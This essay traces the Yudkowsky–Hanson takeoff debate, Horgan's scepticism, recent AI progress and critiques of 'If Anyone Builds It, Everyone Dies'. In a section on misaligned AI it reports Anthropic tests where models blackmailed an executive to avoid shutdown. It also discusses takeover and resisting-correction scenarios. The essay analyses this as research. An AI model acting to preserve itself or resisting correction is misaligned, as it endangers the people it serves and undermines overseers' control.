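He also mentioned that nerve signals travel at about a millionth of the speed of light, and asked why anyone would think the brain's software was closer to optimal than its hardware. He had made a similar comparison in *Hard Takeoff*, a blog post of December 2, 2008, between neurons firing 100 times a second and processors running at two billion cycles a second. These figures suggest that minds could be much faster than human ones, which leaves room for improvement above the human level. But *k* depends on how hard those improvements are to find, and an AI's progress can still fizzle if each one is much harder to find than the last.

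### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's fellow blogger, doubted that any single project could pull so far ahead. The two debated this on *Overcoming Bias* in November and December 2008, five months after the interview. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI's very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools, keeps the results secret, and plans to emerge only when it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If self-improving tools could let a small group race ahead, Engelbart's group should have done it. But Engelbart lost most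 of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Information also leaks between competitors, so the leaders' advances spread.

The gradual change Hanson described would still be fast. He expected people to copy human brains into computers, after which the world economy would double every month to every year, compared with about every 15 years at the time. He claimed that many participants would share the growth.

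Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He argued that the important factor was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. A better text editor helps its designers a little but doesn't change their brains, while an AI could improve the mind that does the inventing. In 2013 he added that better minds should matter more than extra ones, since no number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual work. He thought Hanson's forecast was too low because it left out bigger, faster and better-designed minds. Hanson replied that people can leave something out of a model without thinking it negligible.

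In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky went further and argued that a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stall or explode, because steady progress at a human pace would need the law of diminishing returns to be exactly right. In the same post, he said that no mathematics could predict the process in numbers. A commenter asked how he could then call a gradual takeoff unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that estimating the size of a keyhole is easier than predicting an asteroid's exact path. That is true if someone knows the range of possible paths, but nobody had a comparable list of the ways an AI might improve. In a comment on his post *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he also acknowledged that most AIs would not take off. A self-optimizing compiler, a program that translates code and can improve its own, doesn't explode, he said, because its output is flat or bounded. Someone answered that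 it was then an open question which AIs would take off.

Häggström found Yudkowsky slightly more convincing overall but thought the Engelbart challenge might still be unanswered. He supposed that writing takes up 2 percent of research and an AI's thinking 90 percent. If the writing took no time, research would run only about 2 percent faster. If the thinking took no time, research would run ten times faster, a large but limited gain, because experiments, deliveries and other outside work would still take time. To go further, the AI would have to speed up that work too. Yudkowsky thought a smart enough AI would do so, but Häggström wondered why the same reasoning would not apply to word processors.

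Hanson's particular route now looks less likely because machine learning advanced much faster than brain uploading. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* makes this point and names Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who restated the case for gradual change in 2018, as Hanson's successor.

### What a superintelligence would want

Many AIs advancing together can check one another, but the outcome depends on a single AI's goals if it leaps ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky told Hanson in November 2008 that a mind more powerful than all others could still be "Friendly", his term for an AI with benevolent final values.

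In 2016, Horgan, who had spent years studying whether war might end, told Yudkowsky that he liked to think superintelligent beings would be nonviolent because they would realize that "violence is stupid". He asked whether this was naive, and Yudkowsky answered, "I think so".

Yudkowsky argued that an agent's actions can be stupid, but not its final goals. An action is stupid if it serves the agent's own goals badly, as starting a war usually does for someone who wants peace and prosperity. But calling the goals themselves stupid requires some further goal to judge them by. His example was a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that always takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. If it turns a city into paperclips, it is answering "a different question" from the one people ask when they wonder what they should do, not making a mistake in its calculations. Yudkowsky did allow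 that an agent that hasn't finished working out what it wants may be able to call some of its own guesses stupid.

Horgan's hope also draws on experience among people, who have reasons to cooperate because they can hurt one another. Yudkowsky said those reasons disappear once one side can take the other apart, whatever the weaker side does. The AI he feared "neither loves you nor hates you" and has other uses for the atoms in human bodies.

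Horgan also asked what superintelligences would want, and whether they would feel anything like sexual desire. Yudkowsky called the first part the wrong question. He described all possible minds as a sphere, with everyone who ever lived in one tiny dot near the bottom, because all human brains share the same basic design. He said "artificial intelligence" refers to everything outside the dot, so asking what AIs want makes no more sense than asking what non-humans want. Many AIs would seek matter and energy, which are useful for almost any goal, though he expected exceptions. With enough knowledge, engineers could pick out a mind that does not want to hurt people. They could also build one with sexual desire, just as they could in principle build an airplane that mates with birds, but he saw no point in trying.

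The argument answers Horgan's question by showing that intelligence alone does not guarantee decency, but it does not show that the first superintelligence will be dangerous. Although most minds in the sphere may be indifferent to people, engineers do not choose one at random. Their chance of building a harmful one depends on how well their methods control what an AI wants.

Horgan then asked whether superintelligences would solve the "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why physical processes in a brain are accompanied by experience. Yudkowsky said they would, and that the answer would look "embarrassingly obvious" in retrospect. He gave no argument for this, but his case that superintelligence is dangerous doesn't need one, because a paperclip maximizer would be just as deadly if it felt nothing. Asked whether superintelligences would have free will, he said, "Yes, but they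 won't have the illusion of free will." He did not explain the distinction, but he may have meant that such a mind would make real choices by weighing its options, without imagining that those choices had no causes.

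## What later developments show about the disputed points

### Capable machines and an undeciphered brain

In December 2020, Horgan wrote in the *Scientific American* article "Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?" that machines "will never equal, let alone surpass, our intelligence", though he called this a guess and a hope. His reason had hardly changed since 2008. He thought minds were as mysterious as ever, despite all the progress in neuroscience.

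Neuroscientists still haven't deciphered the neural code, but AI systems have advanced considerably without it. In July 2024 two Google systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. That was enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A year later, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems, a gold-medal score, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

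Mathematics might be a special case, like chess. ARC-AGI, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, uses puzzles with colored grids instead. The solver must work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5 percent in 2024. That December, the company's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computing power.

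These systems run on artificial neural networks, which are loosely based on the brain. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the products and passes on a result. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. The networks don't reproduce the hormones, genes and spike timing that Horgan described in 2008, and researchers built them without having to decode those features of the brain.

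This fits Yudkowsky's comparison with aircraft and birds. In 2007, however, he doubted that powerful AI would arrive between 2020 and 2030 because people understood so little about the mind. Engineers have since made much of their progress without that understanding. The builders of a large network often can't explain how it reaches a particular answer, whereas an aircraft designer can explain why the wing lifts.

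Horgan's argument still holds against uploading, brain implants, and some of Kurzweil's promises about the body. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter, Kurzweil claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty, which does not seem to have happened. Kurzweil's expectation of human-level AI by 2029 has held up much better.

### AI that works on AI

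Yudkowsky's case for an intelligence explosion depends on *k*, the size of each AI-made improvement relative to the one before. Nobody has measured *k*, but at least one AI company now publishes figures on how much AI contributes to the company's work.

Reports on Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI Builds Itself* differ on how much of the company's code its model Claude writes. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder's was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

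The share of code written by AI measures how much of the work AI does, while *k* compares the results of successive rounds of work. Two companies could report the same share even if *k* were above 1 at one and below 1 at the other, and only the first would be on course for an explosion.

The share doesn't even show how much faster research goes, because researchers also choose what to try, run experiments and judge the results. To estimate *k*, a company would have to hold human effort and computing power constant and compare how much each generation of AI improved the next.

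Other measurements point to rapid progress in research skills. Anthropic's essay cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results given its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. The Next Web describes an experiment in which Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026.

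Yudkowsky told Horgan in 2016 that no graph tracked progress toward the kind of AI he cared about. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, now graphs something related. It tracks how long a task AI can complete by itself, measured by the time the task takes a person. The Next Web puts the figure at about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could manage at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR could measure. That is a roughly 240-fold increase in little more than two years. The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four.

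If this line is extended, going from 16 hours to a working month of 160 hours would take about 13 months at the recent pace and 23 at the older one. But these estimates don't show when *k* will exceed 1, because nobody knows what length of task, if any, marks that point. Yudkowsky was therefore right that a trend line can't date an intelligence explosion. He also claimed that nobody can know whether strong AI is near or far, which is harder to defend now that AI writes most of Anthropic's code and can complete tasks that would take a person 16 hours.

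Later developments also only partly support his statement that "AI is a software problem." GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had more than 100 times as many adjustable weights as GPT-2 but almost the same design, so much of its improvement came from scale. Horgan (2023), in *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype*, summarized a talk by the AI entrepreneur and critic Erik Larson, who said that retraining ChatGPT took 3,125 servers running for over three months. But chips alone would not have produced a chatbot, and both GPT-2 and GPT-3 relied on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Software mattered as much as Yudkowsky said, but so did hardware, which Kurzweil had emphasized.

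Computing power could also limit an intelligence explosion. It would be the only limit on the pace in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, which The Decoder describes. AI might redesign its own code in hours, then have to wait for experiments to finish or new chips to arrive. Häggström had pointed to the same kind of limit.

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stall or explode. So far AI has taken on more and more of the work of AI research without doing either. But this does not yet fairly test his argument, because people still direct the research and full self-improvement is still hypothetical.

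### Misaligned AI and more urgent problems

People can now call talk of superintelligence a distraction without assuming that AI will accomplish little. Winograd (2025), a retired Stanford computer scientist, complained in an October talk, *What's up with AI*, that the quarrel between "boosters" and "doomers" diverts attention from problems AI is already causing or soon will. His examples included surveillance, income disparity, the erosion of trust in media and institutions, and the loss of human relationships. In 2008 Horgan had wanted engineers to work on poverty and climate change instead of AI, whereas Winograd wanted them to pay more attention to AI's effects.

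*Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, the abstract of a 2025 talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, objects that both the hopes and the fears treat superintelligence as the decisive moment, as though generative AI were a dim human on a chip who is slowly getting smarter. It compares this to thinking of cars as horseless carriages. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2016 when he compared cars and horses, but he concluded that people should worry more about superintelligence. The abstract instead recommends looking at what becomes cheap and common when machines can do it.

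There is now experimental evidence, as well as thought experiments about paperclips, on whether misaligned AI belongs among the real problems. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which reported tests of 16 leading models from several companies. In one test, a model handling email at an invented company read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of trials, and several models from other companies did so in most of theirs.

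The test shows that a model can act against the people it works for without anyone telling it to, but not how often this would happen in real use. Anthropic's researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, and they knew of no such case outside their tests. An AI that resists being shut down is a mild version of what Yudkowsky warned about, but the paperclip maximizer would also have to be able to overpower everyone who might stop it.

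Anthropic feared in a June 2026 essay, according to The Decoder, that rare cases of misalignment could compound when AI builds AI, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". The company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development. This loss of control is a forecast by a company that builds these systems, and the blackmail test does not establish that it will happen.

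The test makes it harder to separate present problems from speculative ones. People already let AI assistants read their email and act on it, and engineers who want those assistants to behave as intended need much the same methods as engineers who worry about superintelligence. Predictions of extinction may still take attention away from surveillance or inequality, but finding out would require a separate study.

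### Consciousness

Advances in AI have not settled whether a machine can be conscious. Quartz's *The ghost in the AI machine* (March 2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of consciousness, no reliable test for it, and no consensus on how living tissue gives rise to experience. After the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed the debate in *The Atlantic*, the journalist Mathew Ingram wrote about it in *Is Atlantic writer Ted Chiang conscious?* (June 2026). The title points to the old difficulty that people can't observe even another person's experience directly, so they infer it from that person's behavior and similarity to themselves.

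An AI can provide one of these two kinds of evidence without the other. A chatbot can talk fluently about feelings because it learned from text by people who have them, but its hardware is nothing like a brain. The main scientific theories of consciousness disagree about which kind of evidence matters. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when the brain makes its content available to many specialized processes at once, which a computer program might also do. Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi founded and Christof Koch supports, ties consciousness to the physical cause-and-effect structure of a system. On that theory, an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness whatever program it ran, though a machine with a different kind of hardware might have more.

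In October 2023, Horgan published a conversation with a chatbot called Pi and wrote that "we can never be sure if a machine is sentient". His friend Robert Wright had urged him to try Pi after Horgan said that ChatGPT couldn't be as smart as enthusiasts claimed. Horgan was struck by how aware Pi seemed of its own lack of awareness, and joked that it was so genial he began to suspect it of secretly resenting people. In *Can a chatbot be aware that it’s not aware?*, a forum user, C C, reposted his introduction to the conversation.

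None of this affects what the machines can do. A proof can be correct, and a blackmail threat can do damage, whether or not the model that produced it experienced anything. Horgan came near this point in *Should Machines Replace Mathematicians?* (July 2023), which describes John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who follows a manual to answer questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't understand. Searle meant it as an argument that computers don't think, but it also illustrates how a system could give useful or dangerous answers without understanding them.

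### Horgan since 2020

In his 2020 article, Horgan relied on the state of AI research as well as on the mystery of the mind. He returned to Frederick Hayes-Roth, whose predictions about expert systems he had edited in 1984. When Horgan tracked him down in the 1990s to ask how they had turned out, Hayes-Roth laughed and said, "You've got a mean streak." Horgan argued that by 2020 AI had a replication crisis. One review had found that only 15 percent of AI studies shared their code, and critics complained that Google Health had published too little detail for anyone to check its claim that its AI beat humans at diagnosing breast cancer.

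These were sound reasons to doubt particular announcements, but they gave little support to "never", because a field can advance even if many of its papers are exaggerated. Horgan also suspected that Elon Musk, who had called superintelligent AI the biggest crisis facing humanity, was using fear to promote a technology he had invested in. Like Horgan's 2010 remarks about Kurzweil's books and supplements, this is a reason to discount Musk's word, but it doesn't address whether the danger is real.

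ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed Horgan's tone. In his 1993 article "The Death of Proof", he had asked whether the great mathematicians of the next century would be made of silicon. Scott Aaronson later chided him, saying that by the time computers could replace mathematicians in every respect, they might be able to replace science journalists too. Horgan had taken this for a joke, but in July 2023 he wrote that it "seems like a prophesy". He thought machines were already replacing mathematicians, and he compared the future of mathematics to a car factory where robots do the heavy lifting and a few technicians keep watch. A year later, in *The “Horgan Surface” and “The Death of Proof”*, he raised the prospect of proofs that no human could follow.

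Horgan did not come to believe in superintelligence. In October 2023 he invited Larson to speak at Stevens. Larson admitted that ChatGPT had cleared hurdles in language processing that he had not expected anyone to clear soon, but he thought it was probably a dead end because it predicts the next words from past text and has no model of how the world works. He called its habit of inventing answers a "fatal" flaw, since nobody could say in advance which questions would trigger it. He also said that science-fiction stories about hostile machines distract people from misinformation and autonomous weapons. The 2025 Olympiad results count against his prediction of a dead end, though a model that sometimes invents answers still needs a person, or a program like Lean, to check its work.

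A month later, in *Free Will and ChatGPT-Me*, Horgan (2023) repeated Larson's view that ChatGPT mimics understanding and "isn't really intelligent", then wondered whether he was any different. He wrote that he too turned prompts into predictable columns based on past experience, and he doubted that it mattered whether the program ran on brain cells or silicon. On the Scientific American podcast in 2008, he had suggested that the mind might run only in the tissue where it evolved.

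By February 2026 Horgan was willing to imagine a superintelligence, mostly with the help of novels and films. In *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, Horgan (2026) recalled a 1981 drug trip in which he became an all-powerful computer at the end of time. The computer tried to work out why anything exists, ran into a question that no mind could answer, and went mad. Yudkowsky expected superintelligences to solve even the hard problem of consciousness, but Horgan still thought that some mysteries would be beyond them. However, a machine could outdo people at science, business and war without explaining why the universe exists. Horgan also cited the science writer Philip Ball's idea that human minds are a tiny subset of all possible minds. This is close to Yudkowsky's picture of a dot in a sphere, though Horgan did not mention Yudkowsky.

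Horgan evidently still disliked the subject after he changed his mind about what machines can do. *About Cross-Check*, the index to his online journal, lists a column called "The Singularity Cult" from October 2025 and another called "I Hate AI!" from March 2026.

### Yudkowsky's book and its critics

Yudkowsky became more pessimistic. In the 2016 interview, he said that with absolute power he would set up a secret research project on an island, where well-paid scientists could work on AI without publishing results that brought the end of the world closer. He told Horgan he didn't see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for long on a planet full of computers. On April 1, 2022, he announced in a post that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but in it he called it obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment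 problem, as Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that anyone who builds a superintelligence with methods like today's will cause human extinction, and they call for an international halt. In 2016 Yudkowsky had expected this kind of law to achieve little. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, he had been making the book's central argument for almost two decades, and Soares did about half the work of making it readable.

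The book's argument relies on the fact that engineers succeeded without understanding minds. Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training rewards good behavior, but nobody chooses the drives that produce it, and these may lead to different behavior once the system has more power. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners without calories. A superintelligence with such unplanned drives could harm people without hating them. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* quotes an interview in which Yudkowsky compared people to ants under a building site: "we're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build a skyscraper".

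The summary above James Ball's *Spectator* review, *The end is nigh* (2025), calls the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis and bad geopolitical assessment". Ball still credited Yudkowsky with being among the first to take superintelligence seriously. He also credited him with helping to introduce the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to their first funder, so Yudkowsky's warnings helped to start the AI race, which he now wants to stop.

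Aaronson, who in 2008 had thought the Singularity was far off, gave a more useful criticism. In a blog post named after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he recommended the book and said that current events supplied real examples for Yudkowsky's once abstract arguments. But he was much less confident of doom. He was not sure that goals and intelligence are "orthogonal" in any way that matters in practice. Orthogonal here means independent, so that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal.

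Even if such independence is possible, today's models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which could give them values closer to ours than a random mind would have. It could also give them human vices. Some worrying misconduct, such as antisemitic outbursts by chatbots, looks more like imitation of people than like an alien drive. The sweetener comparison is also incomplete, because engineers can test a model and retrain it, whereas evolution involved no such inspection or correction along the way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only until a system is strong enough to resist correction, after which nobody gets a second try.
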